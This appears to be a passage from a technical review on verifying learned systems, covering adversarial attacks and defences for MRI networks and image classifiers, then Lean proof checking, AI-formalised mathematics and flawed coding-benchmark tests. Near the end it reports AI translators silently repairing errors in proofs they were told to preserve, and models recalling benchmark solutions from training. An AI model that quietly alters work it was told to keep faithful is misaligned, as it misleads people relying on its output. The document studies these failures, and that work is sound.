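Now suppose the attack raises the reading to 4.1 and exploits a flaw that makes the network return (1.025, 3.075). The ordinary residual is zero because this pair sums to 4.1. The simulated sensor, however, reads −2.05, and the only pair with this difference and a ratio of three to one is (−3.075, −1.025). Its sum is −4.1, which differs from the received 4.1 by 8.2.

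Saberi and colleagues use this comparison to detect attacks. They subtract the relative residual of the original reconstruction from that of the new one and flag the scan if the difference exceeds a threshold. In their plots, the difference clearly separated attacked from clean scans for both knees and brains, although each dataset needed its own threshold.

Their main aim, however, is to undo the attack. Since the attack changed the network's input only slightly, the method searches near the received input for one with a smaller discrepancy, averaged over the simulated patterns. At each step it moves every entry of the input by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the discrepancy, and then limits the total change to the assumed strength of the attack. The network's weights stay the same. In the example, the search would lower the reading from 4.1 back to 4, where the network returns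 (3,1) and the discrepancy disappears.

### Results and cost

Saberi and colleagues applied the correction to a version of MoDL and compared it with adversarial training and SMUG, both of which require retraining. Most of their attacks could change each pixel of the zero-filled image by up to 1% of the brightness range. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels after each defence.

| Test | SMUG | Adversarial training | Correction | Correction with adversarial training |
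|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees | 28.22 | 33.99 | 35.14 | 36.57 |
| Knees, 2% attack | 21.86 | 30.91 | 33.25 | 33.42 |
| Brains | 29.67 | 34.03 | 36.41 | 35.63 |
| Random sampling pattern | Not tested | 32.22 | 31.82 | 34.12 |

The correction had a higher PSNR than either alternative in three of the four tests, though it tied with adversarial training on structural similarity for knees, at 0.92. Its advantage was larger under the 2% attack, partly because the adversarially trained network was trained only on 1% attacks, while the correction searched a larger region. Adversarial training alone did slightly better with a random sampling pattern.

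The correction also works when the attack's strength is unknown. It starts with a limit of 4% and lowers it until the discrepancy stops improving, which gave 34.72 dB on knees. Simpler defences that need no retraining did worse. Smoothing with 50 noisy copies of the input gave 30.71 dB, and JPEG compression gave 17.29 dB, barely above the undefended network's 16.30 dB. Against the electromagnetic spikes that Saberi and colleagues simulated, which altered 25 points in k-space by up to 6% of the largest value, the correction gave an average PSNR of 33.22 dB.

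On clean scans, the discrepancy is already close to its minimum, so the search effectively stops after one step, and the examples show no loss of quality. But the correction cannot produce a better image than the network would from clean data. It raised the PSNR of four other unrolled networks under attack by about 4 to 15 dB, yet three reached only about 29 dB. The comparison omits their scores on clean data, so the remaining error could come from the attack or the networks themselves.

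The method also needs a network with data-fidelity steps. Without them, even an unattacked output may not fit the measurements, so a discrepancy would not indicate an attack. The correction also helped with a forward model from outside MRI, raising the PSNR under attack from 24.05 to 30.69 dB on photographs of faces with 70% of the pixels missing.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Every step runs the network twice for each simulated pattern and then computes a gradient through both runs. Correcting one image took 6.78 minutes and 21.3 GB of memory, compared with 0.04 minutes and 0.7 GB for an adversarially trained network. Saberi and colleagues argue that their method still takes less computation overall, because adversarial training took about 1,200 minutes and may need repeating for a new kind of attack. By their figures, however, adversarial training takes less total time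 once there are more than about 180 attacked images.

### Attacks designed against the correction

An attacker who knows about the correction can design the perturbation to interfere with it. Saberi and colleagues tested such adaptive attacks by searching for the perturbation r that maximises

‖f(v + r) − f(v)‖² + λg(v + r),

where f is the network and v is its clean input. The function g is the discrepancy that remains after the correction has reduced it as far as it can. The attack therefore tries both to damage the uncorrected image and to leave the correction with a large discrepancy.

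The attack computes g by simulating T steps of the correction and following the gradient back through all of them. Saberi and colleagues also gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence adds to the simulated data, and chose the λ that did the most damage. The table gives the average PSNR on 75 knee slices.

| Attack | No defence | Correction stopped after T steps | Correction run to convergence |
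|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.16 | Not applicable | 34.69 |
| Adaptive, T = 10 | 19.23 | 29.47 | 34.34 |
| Adaptive, T = 25 | 19.32 | 32.79 | 34.16 |
| Adaptive, T = 50 | 19.96 | 33.39 | 34.14 |
| Adaptive, T = 100 | 21.02 | 33.78 | 34.01 |

The strongest adaptive attack lowered the final PSNR by only 0.68 dB. The correction took between 100 and 119 steps on average to converge, and stopping it after ten steps to save time loses about 5 dB.

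Some defences seem robust only because they make gradients hard to compute, which hinders the attack without removing the weakness. Saberi and colleagues checked for this and found that stronger attacks did more damage than weaker ones, and many-step attacks more than single-step ones, as expected of a defence whose gradients are usable.

### False images that pass the check

Saberi and colleagues argue that an attack can fool the correction only if the result has cyclic measurement consistency, and that this would mean the image is also accurate at the skipped frequencies. But consistency does not imply accuracy there, because the simulated measurements come from the image under test and contain no new information about the patient. A false image also passes if it fits the received data and the network can reproduce it from simulated scans.

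Suppose the network in the two-number example has learned that both ratios, 3:1 and 1:3, occur. Given a negative difference, it correctly infers a ratio of 1:3. If an attack again makes it return (1.025, 3.075) for a reading of 4.1, the simulated sensor reads −2.05, and the network infers (1.025, 3.075) again. The sum matches the received reading of 4.1, so the discrepancy is zero and the search makes no correction, even though the true values are still (3, 1).

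A better network can weaken the check. A network that accurately reconstructs unusual anatomy from any sampling pattern will also accurately reproduce a realistic false lesion. The check rejects images that the network cannot reproduce, such as those with severe artifacts, but it cannot tell which of several realistic images belongs to the patient. The Mickey Mouse figure from the earlier brain experiment might also pass. A shifted pattern would record some of the figure as data, and a network that kept it would still predict the right values at the original frequencies, because the figure lay in the null space of the original sampling pattern.

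The adaptive attacks did not search for such an image. A false image that reproduces itself has a g close to zero, but the attack rewards a large g. Saberi and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 10, so this reward always steered the search away from images that pass the check. The attack objective's other term measures the damage before the correction, not after it. The results are therefore good evidence of robustness to attacks meant to keep the correction from converging on a consistent image, but weak evidence of robustness to attacks that give it a consistent false image.

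A more direct test would maximise the error of the corrected image. An attacker could also subtract λg instead of adding it, and aim for a specific false detail, as in the attack that tried to draw a white line. It is unclear whether a 1% perturbation can produce a realistic false image that passes. A larger one plausibly could, since the false ellipses in earlier experiments looked real and fitted the perturbed measurements.

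The grid attack shows that an attacker could defeat any such check by turning the readings into those of a different but plausible patient. The network should then reconstruct that patient, and simulated scans of the result should agree with one another. The attacker needs only a small perturbation if the two patients differ mainly in the null space.

A real measurement that the network never receives could expose the false image. In the two-number example, a sensor that measures the actual difference would give 2, while the false image predicts −2.05. A scanner could similarly record a few extra lines of k-space and use them only for checking. If the attacker could not alter these lines, they would serve the same purpose as the protected meter and reveal false detail that noticeably affects them. The scan would take slightly longer, or the reconstruction would have slightly less data.

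## Learned models used in place of a known forward model

The defences so far rely on a forward model derived from physics, such as the Fourier transform in MRI or the equations of a power grid. Many systems have no such model. For example, no formula turns the label "cat" into a photograph. Other systems, including some scanners, have an accurate model that is too slow to run at every step of a reconstruction. A trained network can be used instead in both cases, but it has its own errors, and an attacker can look for inputs on which those errors are large.

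### Correcting an approximate forward model

In the mildest case, part of the forward model is known. In *On Learned Operator Correction in Inverse Problems*, Lunz, Hauptmann and colleagues (2020) start from an accurate but slow model A and a fast approximation Ã. They train a network F to correct the approximation, so that F(Ãx) is close to Ax for the images x in a training set.

If the approximate model Ã misses something that the true model A records, no correction F can work for every image. Suppose an image is two numbers, and the real sensor reads their sum while the fast approximation reads only the first. The pairs (3,1) and (3,2) should give 4 and 5, but the approximation gives 3 for both, so F must return the same value for both and is wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them. Lunz and colleagues prove more generally that if Ã turns a pattern v into zero and A does not, any correction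 has an error of at least ‖Av‖ on v or −v.

F can still be accurate on familiar images. If every training pair has a ratio of three to one, the rule F(t) = 4t/3 recovers the sum exactly from the first number. But for (3,2), it predicts 4 instead of 5. The forward model now contains a prior, and it will tend to fail on the same unusual patients as a reconstruction network trained on similar data. A learned correction therefore makes the forward model less independent of the network, and so less able to expose the network's errors than a forward model from physics.

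Reconstruction can go wrong even for a typical pair. Most methods reduce the residual by following its gradient. The corrected model depends only on the first number, so the gradient never changes the second. If the reading is 4 and the iteration starts at (0,0), it ends at (3,0). The corrected model predicts 4 for this pair, so the residual is zero, but the real sensor would read 3. Lunz and colleagues prove that a correction applied only to the output of Ã always has this limitation. They add a second network that corrects the transpose of Ã, which turns a residual into a change to the image.

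With both networks in place, they prove that the iteration comes within a chosen distance ε of the answer the accurate model would give. The proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex with constant m, and that the error of each correction stays below mε/8 at every image the iteration passes through. The forward error is first multiplied by the largest factor by which A magnifies a signal. For m = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.0025.

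Lunz and colleagues tested the method on simulated photoacoustic tomography, with a fast model that ignores sound waves arriving at shallow angles to the detector. Corrections trained only on the starting images soon became unreliable, and before the 200th step the corrected gradient pointed partly away from the accurate one. Adding images from later steps to the training data helped a great deal. The table gives the relative error in reconstructed images of small balls.

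| Forward model used | Error |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.11 |
| Fast approximation | 0.55 |
| Corrected, trained on balls | 0.15 |
| Corrected, trained on blood vessels | 0.40 |
| Corrected, trained on blood vessels, penalty weight readjusted | 0.35 |

In the other direction, a correction trained on balls gave poor reconstructions of blood vessels, which have a more complicated structure.

None of these tests involved an attack. The theorem requires small errors for any readings, and an attacker who chooses the readings can steer the iteration towards images on which the corrections are poor. A designer can check for this by running the accurate model, which still exists, once on the finished image. For (3,0), it would predict a reading of 3 and expose the error. Lunz and colleagues point out that in other applications nobody has an accurate model, only measured examples, which also rules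 out their way of training on later steps.

### Analysis by synthesis

Even less is known in advance in classification, where the input is a complete image and the output is one label. The rule that leads from label to image has to be learned entirely from examples. A generative model for each class can serve as this rule. The system measures how well each model can reproduce the input, then chooses the class whose model does it best.

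Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, call their version of this *analysis by synthesis* (ABS). MNIST is a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained one variational autoencoder per digit, which includes a generator G_c that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of class c. To score a class for an image x, the system searches for the z that maximises

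−‖G_c(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) − ‖z‖²/2,

where σ sets how much the residual counts. This is the earlier search with a generative prior, run once for each class with A = I. An autoencoder also has an encoder that estimates z in a single pass, but Schott and colleagues do not use it at test time because an attacker could fool it. Instead, the system tries 8,000 random values of z for each class and refines the best one with 50 gradient steps.

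The search makes it possible to bound the perturbation an attacker needs. Let r be the distance from x to its reconstruction by the correct class, and d the distance from x to the nearest image that a wrong class can produce. Moving x by ε changes its distance to any fixed image by at most ε. The correct class then still has a reconstruction within r + ε, and the wrong class has none closer than d − ε. Without the penalty on z, the label therefore cannot change as long as

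ε < (d − r)/2.

If r = 3 and d = 5, the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 1. Including the penalty lowers this bound by σ²‖z‖²/(2(d + r)), where z belongs to the correct class's reconstruction.

The bound averaged 0.69 over the MNIST test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An earlier method with a formal guarantee had reached 0.48. A perturbation of length 0.69 could change a single pixel by 0.69, or all 784 pixels by about 0.025 each.

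The bound is an estimate rather than a strict certificate, because it assumes that the search finds the closest image of a wrong class. If the search missed a closer one, d would be too large, and so would the bound. Schott and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that their search comes very close to the true minimum.

They also attacked the system with many methods. The table gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found, measured in three ways. Larger numbers mean more robustness.

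| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Length of perturbation | Largest change to a pixel | Number of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| ABS, pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

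ABS did best on the length of the perturbation, the measure its bound covers. Rounding accounts for much of the resistance to small changes in every pixel, since it raised the ordinary network from 0.08 to 0.34 without a generative model. The successful attacks on ABS mostly produced images that looked halfway between two digits. This agrees with the derivation, because changing the label requires moving the input closer to something the other class can produce.

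These attack results are only upper limits on robustness. The search prevents an ordinary gradient calculation, so Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack that moves the input step by step towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class.

The larger problem is that the method did not extend to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it correctly classified only 54% of unperturbed images.

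### Reconstructing an image from its predicted label

An approach that takes less computation is to classify the image first and then check the answer with a learned forward model. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed this for capsule networks in *DARCCC*. In these networks, each class has its own group of output numbers, called a capsule, which encodes whether the class is present and how this instance of it looks. A second network reconstructs the image from the predicted class's capsule alone. If the distance between the reconstruction and the input exceeds a threshold, the system flags the input as adversarial.

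Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, set the reconstruction check's threshold to flag 5% of genuine images. A standard gradient attack on MNIST made the capsule network output the attacker's chosen label in 86% of cases, and the check flagged all of them. Changing the contrast, an ordinary form of corruption, made the network misclassify 92% of the digits, and the check flagged all of those too.

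But the standard attack was not designed to pass the check, so Qin and colleagues built one that alternates between moving the input towards a chosen wrong label and reducing the distance between the input and its reconstruction. The table shows how often this attack both produced that label and escaped detection.

| Images | Capsule network | Convolutional network with the same check |
|---|---|---|
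| MNIST (digits) | 33.7% | 68.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 29.8% | 84.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 79.2% | 97.9% |

When the attacker accepted any wrong label, the capsule network's rates rose to 37.9%, 75.5% and 97.5%. The check made attacks harder on the two simpler datasets but offered little protection on images of house numbers.

Some of these undetected attacks may not be failures of the defence, because if an altered 5 now looks like a 0, the label 0 is arguably correct. Frosst and colleagues observed that an attack that targets both the label and the reconstruction typically has to make the image resemble the other class. Qin and colleagues found the same in many of their examples, and the attack succeeded more often between classes that look alike. The power-grid attack similarly escaped detection because it imitated a different but possible state.

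The evidence for this resemblance is qualitative, so it does not show how many of the 79.2% a person would also have read as the new digit. The attack on house numbers could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, enough to redraw parts of a faint digit. Such a resemblance was rare with the convolutional networks, so most of their undetected errors were real errors.

Qin and colleagues expect difficulties with larger photographs, because two pictures of the same thing can differ greatly pixel by pixel and the class of the main object does not determine the background.

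### How little of an image a label explains

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) quantify this second difficulty in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. A generative model that assigns probabilities to images can also compress them, using fewer bits for more probable images. Giving the model an image's label, which is one of ten classes, can save at most log₂10 (about 3.3) bits on average. Their model needed about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, or roughly 10,800 bits in total, so the label accounts for at most about 0.03% of the information.

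In MRI, a complete image determines every recorded frequency to within the noise, so a large residual means something is wrong. Predicting a photograph from only the label "cat" always leaves a large residual, even when the label is right. Analysis by synthesis and capsules reduce the residual by adding details such as position and style, but they infer those details from the input, which the attacker controls.

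Wrong labels are hard to detect because the label contributes little to the probability a model assigns to an image. A model can be 99.999% confident in one of ten labels if the image is about 20 bits more probable under that label than under each of the others. Fetaya and colleagues found that such gaps are much smaller than the ordinary variation in probability between images. An image paired with the wrong label therefore does not stand out as improbable.

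Choosing between labels is easier than detecting a wrong one, because the background contributes about equally under every label and largely cancels when labels are compared. *Diffusion classifiers* rely on this. They add noise to the image, use a diffusion model to predict the noise once for each possible label, and select the label with the lowest average error. With ten labels and 100 noise samples, classifying one image takes 1,000 runs of the network. Averaging over noise also makes each label's error change more smoothly with the image, which helps in proving a robustness bound. But the bound is useful only if the errors for different labels are far enough apart, and an attacker can still compute gradients through the network.

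Training a better generative model doesn't guarantee robustness either. Fetaya and colleagues prove this by constructing two classes of points in a space with many dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, their construction allows the following case:

- Class 0 lies in a thin shell at a distance of 1 to 1.01 from the centre, except for one point in a thousand that falls inside the shell.
- Class 1 lies at a distance of 2 to 3, except for one point in a million that falls inside the same inner ball.
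- The model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01.

A point in the inner ball is actually a thousand times more likely to belong to class 0. But in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the model places only about one class 0 point in 19 trillion inside the inner ball. It therefore assigns any point there to class 1, at odds of about 19 million to one. On average the model is almost indistinguishable from the truth, because so few points fall inside. Yet an attacker can move nearly any class 0 point inwards by at most 0.01 and get the wrong label. The model also assigns a higher probability to the new point than to the old one, so a test for improbable inputs would not flag it.

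The example is artificial and does not establish that models of photographs fail this way. Fetaya and colleagues tested that separately with a *flow model*, a generative model that can compute an image's exact probability. It correctly classified 99% of MNIST digits and 84% of CIFAR-10 photographs, and it rejected images whose probability fell below a threshold.

They then attacked the label and the threshold together. One attack follows gradients, and another, the *boundary attack*, starts from a real image of the target class and moves it towards the image being attacked while keeping the target label and staying above the threshold. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded undetected within a set distance. Where two figures appear, they come from two ways of training the model.

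| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary | 0% | 100% |

The system would have seemed more robust on photographs than on digits if it had been tested only with the gradient-based attack. The threshold for photographs was strict enough to reject 21% of genuine test images.

Blending pairs of images from different classes helped to explain the result. The path from one image to the other stayed above the threshold throughout in only 0.5% of digit pairs, but in all 1,179 photograph pairs. The blended photographs were on average slightly more probable than the real ones. The boundary attack could therefore move between any two classes of photographs without falling below the threshold.

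To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of these images correctly, but it now also assigned high probability to blends of them. Since the digits were still as easy to recognise, the added background is the likely cause. This test used blends rather than attacks, but it supports the view that a learned forward model loses its value as a check when most of the input is irrelevant to the answer.

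### Purification

*Purification* replaces the input with a nearby plausible image, without using the label, and passes that image to an ordinary classifier. As in denoising, A = I, so an exact fit would return the attacked image unchanged, and all the protection has to come from the prior.

Defense-GAN, an early example, searches the images that a trained generator can produce for the one closest to the input. Suppose the plausible images in the two-number example are the pairs with a ratio of three to one, and an attacker changes (3, 1) to (3.1, 0.9). The closest plausible pair is (3.06, 1.02). Purification shortens the perturbation from 0.14 to 0.06, but the remainder points along the line of plausible pairs, so projecting onto that line cannot remove it.

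Schott and colleagues give two reasons why such defences fail. The first is that many adversarial images look like normal data, so the generator can reproduce them. The second is that the classifier that receives the purified image is as vulnerable as before. They say that Defense-GAN and similar defences were not effective, citing a 2018 study in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked many published defences.

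Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, note that minimising the distance to an attacked image also restores the perturbation. Their method uses no trained generator. It shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, which makes the perturbation look more like random noise, and fits a compressed representation to the small version. It then returns to full size in stages, each time keeping the result close to the enlarged earlier version and allowing for a bounded worst-case difference from the input.

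Lin and colleagues report that their method's average accuracy under attack is 26.45% higher than that of adversarial training across different types of perturbation, and 9.39% higher than that of other purification methods across several attacks. They also argue that the method is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters. This argument is weak on its own, since Genzel and colleagues attacked total-variation minimisation by computing gradients through the steps of its solver. Averaging also does not weaken a perturbation that is the same across each block of pixels.

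### Diffusion models as purifiers

Most recent purification methods add random noise to the input to mask the perturbation, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. The main choice is how much noise to add, since too little may leave the perturbation intact and too much also destroys detail that the classifier needs.

Diffusion models are poor at removing very small disturbances. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained a denoiser on 100,000 face photographs and tested it on photographs with added random noise. At a noise level of 0.05 it hardly brought the image closer to the original, and at lower levels it moved the image further away. Typical adversarial perturbations are smaller than the noise at the 0.05 level.

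Pavlova and Wei also trained two denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 faces. The two made very similar corrections to heavily noisy images, but at a noise level of 0.001 the cosine similarity between their corrections was only 0.55, where 1 means the same direction. At that noise level, the correction depends partly on which faces were in the training set. Pavlova and Wei used random noise and no attacks, so their results show a limit on accuracy but not how an attacker might exploit it.

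In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion purification under attack by placing it in front of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network that supplies image features for many tasks. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 3 grey levels out of 255. The table gives results for the smallest version of DINOv2. The first three columns use unattacked images, and the last gives results under a standard gradient attack with no defence.

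| Task | No purification | Low noise | High noise | Attack, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy, %) | 94.9 | 95.5 | 80.6 | 0.0 |
| Segmentation (overlap, %) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 61.3 | 10.5 |
| Image retrieval (precision, %) | 84.5 | 83.8 | 62.0 | 0.5 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 6.41 |

Low-noise purification barely reduced accuracy on clean images but gave limited protection. Classification accuracy recovered to 46.3% under the standard attack, but only to 2.2% under an attack that also applies random shifts, flips and other changes while searching. Neither attack took the purifier into account. When Belousov and colleagues included the diffusion step in the attack's gradient calculation, low-noise purification became even less effective. The attacker can do this because the purifier is another trained network, with errors that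 can be found by following gradients. A correct Fourier transform also has gradients, but it has no errors for an attacker to find.

High noise protected the network against every attack tried. On clean images, it also reduced classification accuracy by about 15% and retrieval precision by up to 27%, and it raised the depth error of the largest DINOv2 model by 57%. In one example, the purifier removed the main object, a boat, from the picture, replacing an adversarial error with a hallucination.

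The protection may also be weaker than it looks. The attack used only one noise sample at each of its 50 steps, so its gradients were very erratic when the noise was high. When the attack included the high-noise diffusion step, it didn't harm even the undefended network, which suggests that the search had failed. Averaging the gradient over many noise samples at each step would be a better test.

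*Randomized smoothing* avoids depending on the quality of an attack. It works like the smoothing defence for MRI networks, but takes a majority vote over the labels of the noisy copies instead of averaging images. A denoiser may clean each copy first. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that this gives a certificate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies receives the winning label, with p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

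σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified length is 0.64. In practice the system estimates p from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability. The defence as Belousov and colleagues describe it denoises each image without taking a vote, so it has no certificate.

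Like the guarantee for exact correction, the smoothing guarantee holds for any network weights, so errors in the diffusion model don't invalidate it. But smoothing only keeps the label from changing. It doesn't tie part of the output to real measurements, as exact correction does, so a compromised network that labels every image "cat" would still get a perfect certificate.

Certifying large images against changes to every pixel is also difficult. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, changing each one in a 224 × 224 image by 3 grey levels gives a perturbation of length 4.6. Even with σ = 1, where the noise is as large as the whole brightness range, certification would require about 99.9997% of the noisy copies to receive the same label.

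## Checkers, simulators and source texts for systems without a forward model

Generative models make poor checks on classifiers, partly because attackers can exploit the generative models' errors and partly because a label determines so little of what is in a photograph. But some substitutes for a forward model are not trained networks. A small program can check a formal proof, a simulator can predict where a vehicle will stop, and a reader can compare a summary with its source text.

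The imaging results suggest four conditions that a substitute must meet to protect a system as well as a known forward model does. These conditions are not an established standard.

- *Computable*: a user can run the check with the output and the data at hand. The residual meets this condition. The null-space hallucination map does not, because it requires the true image.
- *Independent*: the check compares the output with something the attacker cannot alter. A protected meter on a power grid meets this condition. The simulated scans in the cyclic consistency check do not, because they come from the image under test.
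- *Accurate*: the check's own error has a known limit. With a wrong forward model, an answer can be wrong even in the measured part while the residual is zero.
- *Selective*: few wrong answers pass. A sensor that reads only the sum of two numbers cannot tell (1,3) from (3,1).

### Proof checkers

Of the substitutes for a forward model, proof checking in mathematics comes closest to meeting all four requirements. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write statements and proofs in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the rules are consistent and the kernel has no bugs, no false statement can pass. Exact data consistency is a weaker guarantee, since many wrong images have a residual of zero. The kernel's guarantee holds even if a compromised network wrote the proof, just as exact correction works for any proposal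 z.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses Lean's proof checking in a benchmark of open mathematical problems. The model receives a conjecture stated in Lean and must prove it or its negation. Epoch chose this format because other ways of checking answers accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones, whereas "an accepted proof is a proof". Because the statement is fixed in advance, the model cannot make the task easier by changing it.

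This protection disappears if the model also writes the formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the interval from 0 to 1, including its ends) attains its maximum. A faithful Lean version requires the set K to contain at least one point and states that some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

A model could get this wrong in two ways. If it omits the requirement that K is nonempty, the statement is false for the empty set, so no proof exists and the failed search is a warning. If it reverses the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can equal y. Lean then accepts the proof, and nothing in the result indicates that the theorem is trivial.

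### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). It also released Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

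OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. The proof checker Lean would reject a formal proof that depended on such a sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

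Human reviewers cannot quickly fill this gap. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification.

The formalised results also need review, because somebody has to check that each Lean statement matches the problem it is meant to solve. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this. The check takes much less work than refereeing a long proof, but Lean cannot do it.

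A theorem can be stated faithfully and still settle a less interesting question. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that the construction adds a specially designed external force to the fluid. He considers this case far more questionable than the unforced one. Lean can confirm a theorem about the forced fluid, but mathematicians have to judge how much it matters.

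### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Readers usually learn a result from the written paper, but a Lean proof of the same theorem does not verify the paper's argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why the two proofs can differ. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean revises its translation until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to replace the faulty step to succeed.

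They demonstrated this with a deliberately wrong proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The Navier–Stokes paper also differs from its Lean code. One of the paper's lemmas bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have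 found two distinct proofs. If the code does contain a solution, the final theorem is as secure as its formal statement, but a mathematician who reuses the paper's lemma relies on a result Lean has not checked.

*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs and gives some idea of how often such silent repairs happen. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. It was about eleven times as likely to misrepresent an incorrect step. In one kind of case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, so the dimensions did not match and Lean could not compile the step until the system fixed it. The system made these fixes despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning, including any errors.

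Changing a translation until it compiles hides evidence that something was wrong, as exact correction does in imaging. A designer can keep that evidence by storing the failed translations, since a step that compiled only after several changes warrants a closer look.

*FaithformBench* (2026) tests translators by changing reasoning steps to make them invalid. For example, "n is even, so n² is even" might become "n is even, so n² is odd". If a prover can prove the Lean version of the changed step, the translation was almost certainly unfaithful. A weak prover will miss some of these cases, so the method gives a lower bound on the number of bad translations. The bound assumes that the changes made the steps invalid, which is expected of most changes but not all.

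Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. No translator can therefore be reliable for every text. Like the worst-case theorems in imaging, this result does not show how often translation fails on ordinary papers. The student data are better evidence of that.

### Program tests

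Most software has no formal specification, so developers run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The test inputs act like sensors, so two programs that agree on all of them but differ elsewhere are like two images that differ only in the null space.

Random testing can bound the rate of ordinary failures. If a program passes 300 tests drawn at random from normal use, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of such inputs, because a program with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time. This bound does not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker. For example, a program that misbehaves only when it receives a secret 20-character password will pass practically any random test.

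OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show how tests fail even without an attacker. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, each with tests that come mostly from the developers' own fix. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

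- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the problem did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct program without that function failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description did not ask for. In one case, the original fix had solved three issues, but the problem described only one.
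- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The audit also found that every frontier model it tested could recall parts of some problems or their solutions from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter from later release notes. This recall undermines the score as a measure of ability more than it undermines the tests as a check on the program, because a remembered fix can still be correct.

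The audit selected problems that a model often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct programs. Tests that accept incorrect programs matter more for a defence, and the later audit of SWE-bench Pro measured those too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks have serious faults, including tests that let incomplete fixes pass. A review by AI agents with a final human judgment found such tests in 4.1% of the tasks, while human engineers named them as the most common problem in 9.4%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true share may be higher.

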